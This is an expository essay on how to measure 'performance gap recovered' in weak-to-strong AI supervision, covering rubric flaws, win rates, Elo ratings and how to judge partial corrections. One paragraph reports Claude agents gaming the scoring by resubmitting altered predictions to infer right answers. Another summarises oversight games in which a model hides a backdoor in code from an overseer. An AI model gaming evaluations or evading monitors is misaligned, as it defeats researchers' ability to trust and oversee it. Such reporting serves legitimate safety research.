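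The share of the headroom closed by the best methods ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for exploiting flaws in a stated goal, with deception at 82 percent. Chen and colleagues point out that these figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. But for all ten behaviors, the top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

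One of their experiments lets us compare the two denominators directly. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the resulting model closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. If we take the released model as the ceiling, the recovery is 65/72, or 90 percent. Anthropic describes the experimental model as nearly matching its production models, which is fair, but more than a third of the gap to a perfect score remained.

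Physics teachers have used the same formula for decades, which they call normalized gain. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected the scores of 6,542 students on tests taken before and after 62 introductory courses. He divided each class's average improvement by the largest improvement it could have made. Traditional lecture courses averaged 0.23, and courses in which students discussed problems and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48.

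Hake defended the formula with an argument that also applies to weak-to-strong experiments. Classes that start with high scores have less room to improve, so raw improvement was negatively correlated with the starting score (−0.49). Normalized gain was almost uncorrelated with the starting score (+0.02), so it seemed a fair way to compare classes that started at different levels.

Later studies disagreed about this. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, examined 4,551 students in 89 courses and found that normalized gain favors groups with high starting scores. They cite one earlier study that found the same bias and another that found the opposite. They also cite a study in which men appeared to learn more than women by normalized gain but not by any other measure. They tested Cohen's d as an alternative, which divides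 the improvement by the spread of the scores instead of by the largest improvement possible.

The dispute is a reason to be cautious when comparing students whose supervisors started at different levels. A model that goes from 20 to 60 and one that goes from 90 to 95 have both closed half the gap to 100, but getting the same result from the formula doesn't mean the two gains are equally difficult or valuable.

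A second problem is whether to average the scores before calculating the ratio or calculate it for each task and then average the ratios. Suppose the supervisor scores 20 and 90 on two tasks and the student scores 60 and 80. The average score rises from 55 to 70, which closes a third of the gap to 100. But the student closed half the gap on the first task, a ratio of 0.5, and lost as much as it could have gained on the second, a ratio of −1. The average of these ratios is −0.25, which suggests the student did worse than the supervisor even though its average score was higher.

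In physics education, *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026) credits Lei Bao with showing that the two calculations generally differ. According to *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019), the difference can be useful, because the class-level figure is higher when students with low starting scores gained more. The difference is usually small in real classes, but a single very high starting score can make it large. Jeffrey Marx and Karen Cummings proposed dividing each loss by the points a student had to lose, which makes the second task's result −10/90 and the average 0.19. Averaging the scores first also avoids the problem, but it hides which tasks improved.

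### When the rubric is at fault

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail, several of which change PGR directly. Suppose a student corrects the supervisor's false vote count but not its false closing date, while the ceiling gets both right. With one criterion for each fact, PGR is 0.50. If a single yes-or-no criterion covers both, PGR is 0. If the rubric has one criterion for the date and two differently worded criteria for the vote count, PGR is 0.67.

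Vague criteria, such as "is informative", leave judges to apply their own standards. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to a criterion raised agreement between model judges and people by a few points. When a language model expanded the criteria, agreement fell by about 20 points under yes-or-no scoring.

A rubric's weights can also be wrong. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. A panel of simulated experts decided which criteria were essential, so this may partly reflect disagreement between a language model and the humans who wrote the rubrics. Even with sensible weights, an output that fails an essential criterion can still score well, keeping as much as 90 percent of the points if the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria.

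*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by setting the whole score to 0 if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Suppose the essential criteria in the ten-criterion example are the two that the supervisor got wrong. Student A still fails them after deleting the false statements, so it scores 0, like the supervisor. Student B scores 70, and its PGR rises from 0.55 to 0.74.

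Researchers increasingly have models write the rubrics, with mixed results. In *RubricBench* (2026), judges did better with rubrics they wrote themselves than with none, but human-written rubrics improved their performance by about a further 26 percent. Gunjal and colleagues, however, got similar results from training on human-written and model-written rubrics, as long as the model could see a good answer while writing them.

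Some criteria can also be inferred from the question alone. Wang and colleagues found that between 11.9 and 34.1 percent of criteria in existing datasets for research plans had this flaw. A student could meet those criteria by paraphrasing the question, and its higher score would look as if the student had corrected its supervisor. Wang and colleagues reduced the share to 3.7 percent by taking the question and the criteria from different parts of each paper.

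Scores can also crowd near the top of the scale. Yu and colleagues give the example of a text-similarity score that can exceed 0.9 for both a response with one mistake and a response with ten. A narrow range does not by itself distort PGR. In a text of 200 characters, the weak supervisor might make ten mistakes and score 0.95, the strong model it supervises might make five and score 0.975, and the strong ceiling might make one and score 0.995. PGR is then 0.56, the same as if it were calculated from the number of mistakes.

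Rubric scores distort PGR when the rubric has no criteria that separate good outputs from better ones. If the student and the ceiling both meet every criterion, PGR is 1 even if the ceiling's outputs are clearly better. *GenRubric* (2026) tests how well rubrics separate strong responses, using only the three responses to each question that scored highest on an expert's rubric. Rubrics written by the language model Kimi-K2.5 ranked only 45 percent of the pairs in the same order as the expert's rubric did.

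In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), attempts with very high rubric scores were more likely to reach the right result, but small and moderate score differences did not reliably measure scientific quality. If a supervisor scores 91 and the ceiling is 97, PGR depends entirely on small differences.

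## Win rates and Elo-style ratings as the basis of the measure

A judge can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. This needs no rubric and is a common way to evaluate chat models. But the resulting win rate depends on the opponent as well as the model, so the same student can have different PGRs against different opponents.

### Win rates and ties

If the judge prefers the student's summary to the supervisor's for 70 of 100 articles, the student's win rate against the supervisor is 70 percent. Two equally good models each win about half the time.

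Some judges can also declare a tie. Researchers can count a tie as half a win, exclude it, or include it in the total without counting it as a win. *MACPO* (2024), which introduces a weak-to-strong training method for chat models, reports wins, ties and losses separately. In one set of comparisons, its student won 89 percent, tied 9 percent and lost 2 percent against a student finetuned with no special technique. The win rate is 93.5 percent if ties count as half wins, 97.8 percent if they are excluded, and 89 percent if they are included but not counted as wins. *MACPO* averages the win percentage minus the loss percentage, which is 87 here. This is the half-win figure rescaled to run from −100 to 100, so it would give the same PGR.

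Leaving ties out can change PGR a lot. In the following example, the student and the ceiling each face the supervisor on 100 articles.

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties as half wins | Ties left out | Ties as no win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 75% | 30% |
| Ceiling | 70 | 20 | 10 | 80% | 87.5% | 70% |
| PGR | | | | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The supervisor's own score is 50 percent in the first two cases. It is 0 in the last, because the supervisor always ties with itself. Dropping the ties doubles PGR because the calculation then ignores the 60 articles on which the judge saw no improvement. Counting ties as half wins keeps those articles in the average.

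AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts, needs no separate rule for ties. As *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) explains, its win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's reply. A prompt on which the judge has no preference therefore counts as 0.5, or half a win.

### Which opponent?

The opponent can be the supervisor, the ceiling or an outside model, the reference opponent. If it is the supervisor, the supervisor's own win rate is 50 percent, and PGR becomes

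PGR = (student's win rate − 50) / (ceiling's win rate − 50)

A student that beats its supervisor 70 percent of the time has not necessarily recovered 70 percent of the performance gap, because the performance gap recovered (PGR) also depends on the ceiling's win rate. If the ceiling also beats the supervisor 70 percent of the time, PGR is 1. If the ceiling wins 95 percent of the time, the student is 20 points above the 50 percent baseline and the ceiling is 45 points above it, so PGR is 20/45, or 0.44.

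A win also doesn't show how much better the winning output was. Suppose the student copies the supervisor's summaries but corrects one misspelled name in each, and the judge always notices. The student then wins every comparison with the supervisor. The ceiling writes far better summaries but also wins every comparison, so PGR is 1. If the ceiling is the opponent instead, the supervisor and the student both lose every comparison, and PGR is 0. If the supervisor, student and ceiling scored 40, 41 and 80 percent on a rubric, PGR would be 0.025.

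A student that greatly improves 40 percent of the summaries and makes the other 60 percent slightly worse wins only 40 percent of its comparisons with the supervisor, so its PGR is negative even though the average quality of its summaries may have risen.

Judges are usually less consistent than this. They may prefer a slightly better output 55 percent of the time and a much better one 90 percent of the time, in which case the win rate does give some information about the size of the improvement.

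### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model makes that relationship exact. It gives each model a strength β, and the probability that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

The difference βᵢ − βⱼ equals the log-odds of a win, ln(P / (1 − P)). A difference of 0 means a win rate of 50 percent, 1 means 73 percent and 2 means 88 percent.

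Now suppose the supervisor has strength 0, the student 1 and the ceiling 2, so the student is halfway between the other two in strength. The table shows their win rates against three opponents, with a model counted as winning half its comparisons with itself.

| Opponent | Supervisor wins | Student wins | Ceiling wins | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (strength 0) | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 0.61 |
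| Ceiling (strength 2) | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 0.39 |
| Outside model (strength 4) | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 0.29 |

The three models and their outputs are the same in every row. PGR changes because win rates must stay between 0 and 100 percent, so the same gain in strength changes the win rate less near either end. Against a weak opponent, the student wins most comparisons, which leaves little for the ceiling to add. The student loses nearly every comparison against a strong opponent, so most of the increase in win rate comes between the student and the ceiling. PGR would approach 0.73 with even weaker opponents and 0.27 with even stronger ones.

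If the Bradley–Terry model holds, changing the opponent doesn't change which of two students ranks higher, as long as they share a supervisor and a ceiling. But PGRs from papers that use different opponents are hard to compare, because PGR tends to be lower against a very strong reference opponent than against the supervisor.

A simple fix is to convert each win rate into log-odds before calculating PGR. The win rates in the last row become −4, −3 and −2, and PGR is 0.50. The other two rows also give 0.50. But log-odds are sensitive to small errors when win rates are close to 0 or 100 percent. For example, a win rate of 1.8 percent on 805 prompts is about 14 wins.

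### Elo ratings

An Elo rating is a Bradley–Terry strength in different units. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, or a win rate of 91 percent, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

If we give the supervisor in the example a rating of 1000, the student's rating is 1174 and the ceiling's is 1347. PGR is again 0.50, and would be the same for any other starting rating.

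To fit the ratings, researchers count how often each model beat each of the others. They then look for the set of ratings that makes those results most likely, which means maximizing

Σ Wᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j)

where Wᵢⱼ is the number of times model i beat model j. With only two models, the answer is simple. A model that wins 70 of 100 comparisons gets a lead of 147 points, because that lead predicts a 70 percent win rate. With more models, a single set of ratings has to account for all the pairs at once, and the fit is usually a compromise.

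Equal differences in Elo rating are equal differences in the log-odds of winning, but not necessarily in quality. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) defines an Elo rating as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a player's underlying strength. On the strength scale, the supervisor, student and ceiling in the example are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so PGR is 0.27 instead of the 0.50 given by Elo ratings. Both scales predict the same wins and losses, so no number of comparisons can show which figure is right.

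A rating is also specific to a task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well weaker models can monitor stronger ones. They had models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent that tries to evade it. In one, a model hides a backdoor in a computer program and the overseer checks the program for hidden behavior. The researchers gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an evader, then compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chat replies.

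A model's rating on a task can be modelled as a straight-line function of its general rating, with a flat stretch at each end. Below some level of general ability a model cannot do the task at all, and above another level further ability does not help. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling have general ratings of 1100, 1200 and 1300, but task ratings stop rising once the general rating reaches 1200. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is then 0.50 on the general ratings but 1 on the task ratings, because the student and the ceiling have the same task rating.

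The slopes also varied by game. For an overseer 400 general points below the model it oversees, Engels and colleagues estimated a success rate of 51.7 percent in a debate game and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent in the other three. These estimates allow for intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. They are extrapolations, because the general ratings of the models tested spanned only 274 points. None of the games involved training on weak labels. Engels and colleagues say one could calculate ratings for that task too, but they left this to future work.

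### When one rating per model is not enough

Ratings remove the dependence on a single opponent only if one number per model predicts the win rate between every pair of models. This condition can fail even with a perfectly consistent judge, because some prompts separate the models more than others.

Suppose that on half of the prompts the supervisor, student and ceiling do equally well, and on the other half their strengths are 0, 2 and 4. Averaged over all prompts, the student beats the supervisor 69 percent of the time, and the ceiling beats the student 69 percent of the time. From these figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the ceiling beats the supervisor 83 percent of the time, but the actual figure is 74 percent. PGR now depends on the opponent even when win rates are converted into log-odds. It is 0.76 with the supervisor as the only opponent and 0.24 with the ceiling. If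 the judge compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted ratings put the student exactly halfway between the supervisor and the ceiling, but only because this example is symmetrical.

A judge's preferences can also be non-transitive, which means no ranking fits them. For example, a judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If three models each beat the next one 60 percent of the time in such a cycle, and the judge compares every pair equally often, all three get the same rating. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is then 0, so PGR is undefined.

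PGR can be inconsistent even when the win rates don't form a cycle. Suppose the student beats the supervisor 60 percent of the time, the ceiling beats the supervisor 70 percent of the time, and the student beats the ceiling 55 percent of the time. With the supervisor as the opponent, PGR is 10/20, or 0.50. With the ceiling as the opponent, the supervisor wins 30 percent of the time and the student 55 percent, so PGR is 25/20, or 1.25. Ratings fitted to all three pairs give the student and the ceiling the same strength, so PGR is 1.

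*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested how often model judges have non-transitive preferences. A judge compared each pair within groups of three chat models on AlpacaEval's instructions. Preferences were non-transitive on 4 to 8 percent of the instructions with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and on 21 to 23 percent with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were most often non-transitive when the three models were similar in quality. This is a problem for PGR because a successful student is close to its ceiling.

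Most of these contradictions disappeared in the averages. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models and found no cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A overall, when each pair of replies was judged in both orders. But the win rates still did not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons evenly, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent of the time.

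The difference is about 33 Elo points, which is small for a ranking but matters more for PGR. If Claude 3 Opus were the supervisor, GPT-4 Turbo the student and GPT-4o the ceiling, PGR would be 1 with the ceiling as the opponent and 22/18, or about 1.22, with the supervisor as the opponent.

The choice of opponent also affected the models' ranks, as well as the spacing of their scores. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the opponent, and only 20 percent kept the same rank throughout. Many of the changes may be swaps between models of nearly equal quality.

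Better prompts do not seem to solve the problem. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly, while asking it to reason first or allowing ties made non-transitive preferences more common. *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes cleaning the data used to train judges, also describes the improvement from different prompts as limited. Xu and colleagues instead recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results. Because this requires many comparisons, they also propose choosing opponents close to a new model's estimated strength. A model added to a leaderboard of 20 then needs to be compared with about 5 opponents instead of 19.

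With more opponents, the ratings depend less on any one of them, but they still depend on the pool as a whole. In the example with win rates of 60, 70 and 55 percent, the student and the ceiling have equal ratings because they win equally often overall. If we add a fourth model that the ceiling beats more often than the student does, the ceiling moves ahead and PGR falls below 1, even though the student hasn't changed. Adding many near-copies of one model has a similar effect, because results against that model then count many times. If the Bradley–Terry model fitted perfectly, neither change would matter apart from random error.

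Ratings also fail when one model always wins. Suppose the student and the ceiling both beat the supervisor in all 100 comparisons. Lowering the supervisor's rating always makes this result more likely, so its best-fit rating is infinitely low. As the supervisor's rating falls, PGR approaches 1, even if the ceiling is clearly better than the student.

In practice, the software stops at some large number, or the researcher adds a correction that prevents extreme ratings, and PGR depends on the correction. Suppose the ceiling is 200 points above the student. If we treat the student's perfect record as 99 wins out of 100, its lead over the supervisor is 798 points and PGR is 0.80. If we treat it as 999 wins out of 1,000, the lead is 1,200 points and PGR is 0.86. It is better to add models of intermediate quality that sometimes lose to the supervisor and sometimes beat the student. All ratings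 are finite if, however we divide the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

### Length-controlled win rates

Model judges tend to prefer longer replies, so a student can raise its win rate just by writing more. AlpacaEval 2 therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate. It uses a logistic regression to predict the probability of a win from the instruction, the model, and the difference in length between the two replies (*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, 2025). The benchmark then sets the length difference to zero (*SP^2DPO*, 2026) and calculates how often the model would win if both replies were equally long.

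A model's ordinary and length-controlled win rates can move in opposite directions. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, most of the training methods tested raised a small model's ordinary win rate, but many of them lowered its length-controlled win rate. The method with the highest length-controlled win rate reached about 17 percent on that measure and about 36 percent without the control.

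Length control also makes automatic rankings agree better with people's. Xu and colleagues found that it raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena from 81.4 to 95.0 percent. Comparing all pairs of models instead of using one opponent raised the correlation only slightly further, to 96.4 percent. Length therefore seems to distort rankings much more than the choice of opponent, although rank correlation doesn't measure whether the gaps between models are the right size.

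The drawback of length control is that improving an output sometimes makes it longer. The student's summary of the harbor bridge article was longer than the supervisor's because it added the date and the cost. If a student usually corrects omissions by writing more, length control may remove some of the credit for real corrections. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a possible example of length control lowering a score. A model trained on GPT-4o's preferences did unexpectedly badly on AlpacaEval 2, and the paper gives length control as the likely explanation, since the model's replies were about 200 characters longer than a comparison model's. The win rates don't show whether those extra characters were padding or useful detail.

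### Weak-to-strong results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

The most detailed win rates for weak-to-strong training come from *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*. Its method needs two versions of the weak model, one from before preference training and one from after. It generates training replies by favoring words that preference training made more likely, because these should reflect what the weak model learned about good replies. The strong model first learns to imitate the generated replies and then to prefer them to its own.

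In the main experiment, the weak model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the strong model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2 compared responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, used the same judge but compared responses with those of an older version of GPT-4. The style-controlled figures for Arena-Hard adjust for length and formatting.

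| Win rate, % | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model before preference training | 13.8 | 14.3 | 30.5 | 33.8 |
| Weak model after preference training | 29.4 | 34.9 | 42.4 | 44.3 |
| Untrained strong model | 32.3 | 30.2 | 38.3 | 40.1 |
| Student imitating the earlier weak model | 17.8 | 17.2 | 27.4 | 31.3 |
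| Student imitating the later weak model | 33.0 | 31.0 | 38.9 | 40.7 |
| Student, contrastive method | 43.0 | 51.9 | 54.5 | 61.2 |

The student trained with the contrastive method beat both the weak model and the untrained strong model on every measure, but the size of the improvement varied. Its gain over the untrained strong model was 21.7 points on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate and 10.7 points with length control. With GPT-5 as the judge, the win rates were lower, but the length-controlled gain was almost the same, at 10.6 points.

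PGR cannot be calculated for these results because the tables include no ceiling. A win rate of 100 percent would be a poor substitute, since it only means that the judge always prefers the student to GPT-4 Turbo.

We can still tell the sign of PGR if we assume that a ceiling would have outscored the weak model. For the student that imitated the later weak model, the sign depends on whether the win rate is adjusted for length. On AlpacaEval 2, the student's length-controlled win rate was higher than its supervisor's (33.0% to 29.4%), but its raw win rate was lower (31.0% to 34.9%). The raw figures each have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the raw difference is less certain.

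The student that imitated the earlier weak model scored 17.8 on the length-controlled measure against its supervisor's 13.8, so its PGR would be positive. But the strong model had scored 32.3 before this training, so imitating the weak model cut its win rate by almost half. As with the multiple-choice results in *Trust Functions*, PGR is misleading here without the strong model's score before training.

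The names "weak" and "strong" are not always accurate either. In a second experiment, with Llama models, the weak model reached a length-controlled win rate of 31.4 percent after preference training, while the larger untrained model scored 28.1 percent. The smaller model was therefore better at this task, according to this judge, before any weak-to-strong training. The contrastive method raised the larger model to 38.3 percent.

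The same paper also tested the method from *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024), which rewards the strong model for favoring the replies that preference training made more likely in the weak model. The Qwen student trained this way reached a length-controlled win rate of only 18.6 percent. However, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* modified the method by replacing responses from an external dataset with the weak model's own, which it acknowledges lowers performance.

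A weak model can also guide a strong one without training it. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a large model write several possible continuations of a reply, a few words at a time. They scored each continuation by how much more likely preference training had made it under a small model, and the large model continued from the highest-scoring ones. The small models won only about 10 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, but their guidance raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 34.4 to 37.9 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's from 16.0 to 20.1 percent.

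The two gains in win rate are similar, at 3.5 and 4.1 points, but in Elo terms they are about 26 and 48 points, because a point of win rate represents a larger difference in strength when the win rate is low. These results have no ceiling because Zhou and colleagues couldn't reproduce the small models' exact training, so they did not train the large models directly for this benchmark. They did include directly trained models in a simpler summarization experiment, where guidance from a small GPT-2 model nearly matched direct training, although the measure was a reward model's score instead of a win rate.

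In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained a true ceiling for chat. Their weak supervisor, OPT-125M, chose the better of two existing replies instead of writing its own. They trained one copy of a larger model, the student, on those choices and another copy, the ceiling, on human choices for the same pairs. When GPT-4 compared the two copies' replies to 100 prompts, the student won close to half the time. The result was similar for five student models, including Llama 2 and Mistral.

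If the student wins exactly half of its comparisons with the ceiling, PGR is 1 for any supervisor win rate below 50 percent. But with 100 prompts, the student's win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points. If the supervisor would win 30 percent against the ceiling, PGR could be from 0.5 to 1.5. If it would win 10 percent, the range is 0.75 to 1.25. Tao and Li do not report how good the supervisor's replies are, so we cannot tell which range applies.

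The reward model's scores allow a comparison with the untrained strong model. For a student with 1.3 billion parameters, training on the weak model's choices raised the average score by 2.61 over the untrained model, and training on human choices, which sets the ceiling, raised it by 2.41. The student trained on the weak model's choices therefore recovered 108 percent of the ceiling's improvement.

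This is less impressive than it sounds, because the improvement depended only partly on correct labels. The weak model agreed with people on 60.6 percent of the pairs. When Tao and Li trained a student only on the pairs where the weak model disagreed with people, its score still rose by 1.79, or 74 percent of the ceiling's improvement. They argue that many of the human choices were poor. In 44.3 percent of the disagreements, the reward model gave the higher score to the reply that the weak model chose. The student may also have learned mainly what a chat reply should look like, which it could have picked up from either reply in a pair.

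### Predicting preferences

Tao and Li also show why the quality of a model's replies differs from its accuracy at predicting which reply people prefer. A supervisor that agreed with people only 60.6 percent of the time produced a student whose replies were about as good as the ceiling model's. Burns and colleagues, who scored accuracy at predicting preferences, found much lower PGRs.

When a model predicts preferences, it acts as the judge and has no opponent, so PGR does not have the problems described above. But the model's accuracy does not directly measure how well it writes.

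The PGRs in Anthropic's April 2026 study, 0.23 for two researchers and 0.97 for Claude agents, are based on this kind of accuracy. Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong model. The student did not write any replies, so neither figure measures how well it writes compared with the ceiling model.

The agents' best method also transferred to two other classification tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the method's PGR was 0.94 for judging solutions to math problems and 0.47 for judging code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on code.

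Right-or-wrong scoring made one kind of cheating easy. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. Some changed their prediction on a single question and worked out the correct answer from whether PGR went up or down. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 also used a dataset of preferences between chat replies. Wen and colleagues tested a method that estimates which weak labels are wrong and corrects them using the large model's own preferences. The method had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models but brought no significant gain on Sonnet 4. The researchers think it failed because the large model's preferences were too weak. They had asked the model only for a one-word choice between A and B, and letting it reason first might have worked better.

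To turn this kind of result into a win rate, researchers would have to train three chat models, one using the student's predictions, one using the supervisor's and one using the ceiling's, and have a judge compare their replies.

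## When a flawed output counts as partly fixed

Whatever kind of score is used to calculate PGR, a PGR of 0.50 can mean that the student improved every one of its supervisor's summaries halfway, or that it fixed half of them completely and left the rest as bad as before. To tell which happened, we have to compare the two models' outputs one by one and decide when a flawed output counts as partly fixed.

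### Answering afresh and editing a draft

Researchers use "correction" to mean two things. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the student normally answers a test question without seeing the supervisor's answer, and we say that it corrected the supervisor if its own answer is better. Correction can also mean that a model edits a draft.

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models to edit the replies of other models, including much larger ones. Each training example had a question, an answer, and a revised answer by GPT-4, Llama 2 or a human annotator. They trained the editor first to copy answers unchanged and then to revise them, and it learned to change poor drafts more than good ones. When a 7-billion-parameter editor revised GPT-4's replies, the revisions' win rate against the originals exceeded their loss rate by 17.5 percentage points for helpfulness and 26.9 for harmlessness.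 *Stream Aligner* (2025) edits one sentence at a time, copying correct sentences and rewriting the others.

Ji and colleagues also trained larger models on the edited replies, a method they call weak-to-strong correction. But the weak model does the correcting, and they compare the trained strong model with the same model before training, not with the weak model.

When an editor revises an output, we can see which words changed and judge whether each change helped. We can't do this for a student that writes its own answer from scratch. If its summary doesn't mention the council's vote, we can't tell whether it avoided the supervisor's mistake or just picked other facts.

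Asking the student to edit the supervisor's output would give us a record of its changes, but it would be a different experiment, because drafts influence editors. In *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) had people and language models edit translations, and the edited versions stayed similar to the drafts. When Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, average PGR fell almost to zero.

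### Four tests on five cases

In the harbor bridge article, the council voted 7 to 4 to close the bridge for nine months. The table below has three pairs of summaries of that article, one pair of proofs that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, and one pair of replies to someone who asked for a vegetarian dinner.

| Case | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Half-corrected summary | "The council voted unanimously to close the bridge for six months." | "The council voted 7 to 4 to close the bridge for six months." |
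| Deleted claim | "The council voted unanimously to close the bridge for nine months." | "The council voted to close the bridge for nine months." |
| Polished summary | "Council was vote unanimous for close the bridge nine months." | "The council voted unanimously to close the bridge for nine months." |
| Proof | Shows only that n³ − n is divisible by 2 | Shows only that n³ − n is divisible by 3 |
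| New recipe | A lasagna made with beef stock | A good chickpea curry |

A number is divisible by 6 only if it is divisible by both 2 and 3, so each proof is missing a part that the other includes.

There are at least four ways to test whether the student partly fixed the supervisor's output. One is to check whether its total score rose. Another is to check whether it became acceptable, meaning here that someone could use it as it is because it does what they asked and contains nothing false. A third is to check whether it improved in at least one quality, such as accuracy, completeness or clarity, without getting worse in any other. A fourth is to check whether a specific error is gone, with no new one in its place.

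| Case | Score rises | Reaches the standard | Better in something, worse in nothing | Error gone, no new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-corrected summary | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted claim | If a false claim scores below an omission | Yes | If a false claim adds nothing to completeness | If an omission is not an error |
| Polished summary | If style counts | No | If style counts | No |
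| Proof | No, if the gaps are equally serious | No | No | No |
| New recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An output can be counted as partly fixed if its score rises. PGR relies on this test, since it averages total scores, but a score can rise for reasons unrelated to the error. Readers of the polished summary will still believe that the vote was unanimous, and they may believe it more readily now that the sentence reads well. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) describes a similar "telephone game" effect among people editing machine translations, who fixed the obvious errors in a sentence but left a mistranslation that read fluently. Their edits still raised the translations' average score.

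A defender of the test can reply that the polished summary is better because the original was hard to read. That seems true to me only of overall quality, so the test should report a separate accuracy score alongside the total.

A test that counts only acceptable outputs as fixed gives no credit for progress below the standard, so the half-corrected summary fails even though it has one false claim instead of two. This strictness suits some outputs. Fixing one of two gaps in a proof still leaves the proof incomplete, and a reader who can't check a summary may mainly want to know how often such summaries contain no false claims.

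Changing the standard can even reverse the result. Liu and colleagues had a language model edit the output of the best English–German translation system they used. They scored errors on a scale where 0 is perfect and a single major error adds 5 points. The share of translations with no errors rose by 2.2 percentage points from 33.5 percent. But the share scoring 5 or worse also rose, from 26.5 to 27.2 percent, and the average got slightly worse, from 3.30 to 3.36. The editing helped if only error-free translations count as acceptable, but did harm if any score better than 5 does. Each change involved only about ten translations or fewer, so this example shows that the two standards can give opposite results, but it is little evidence of how well the editor performs.

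One test counts an output as partly fixed if it improves on at least one quality and gets worse on none. The test becomes harder to pass as we score more qualities. If each quality has an independent 10 percent chance of getting worse, 73 percent of outputs avoid any loss across three qualities, but only 35 percent do across ten. A summary that adds an important fact might fail because it is slightly longer.

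The test's advantage is that it needs no weights, so we don't have to decide how much clarity makes up for an inaccuracy. We only need to know whether each quality went up or down, and an ordinal scale is enough for that. Failing the test doesn't mean the output got worse overall, but somebody then has to decide whether the gain was worth the loss. For example, Ji and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model to prefer edited replies to the originals, and its score rose by 68.4 points for harmlessness and fell by 9.6 for helpfulness.

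**The error is gone.** This test is closest to what people usually mean by correction, but it is difficult to apply. Liu and colleagues wanted to count the errors their editors had fixed, but it was hard to determine automatically whether a particular error was gone, so they compared total numbers of errors instead. *Leveraging GPT-4 for Automatic Translation Post-Editing* (2023) reports that GPT-4 changed more than 60 percent of the major errors people had marked in English–German translations and more than 70 percent in Chinese–English ones, but the new wording may still be wrong.

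Judges can check each error directly, but the test still needs a rule for errors that are only partly fixed. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, had three language models mark each grammatical error in a text as resolved, partial or missed, and counted "partial" as not resolved.

A deeper problem is that a student can pass by avoiding the supervisor's error without correcting it. The curry contains no beef stock, but the student might have used beef stock too if it had made a lasagna. We can therefore replace the yes-or-no judgment by sorting the supervisor's errors into those the student corrected, avoided or repeated, and counting the student's new errors separately. The half-corrected summary has one corrected error and one repeated error. The deleted claim and the beef stock are avoided errors, and the student's proof corrects one gap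 and introduces another. Asking the student directly whether beef stock is vegetarian would show whether it could have corrected that error.

### Repair and damage

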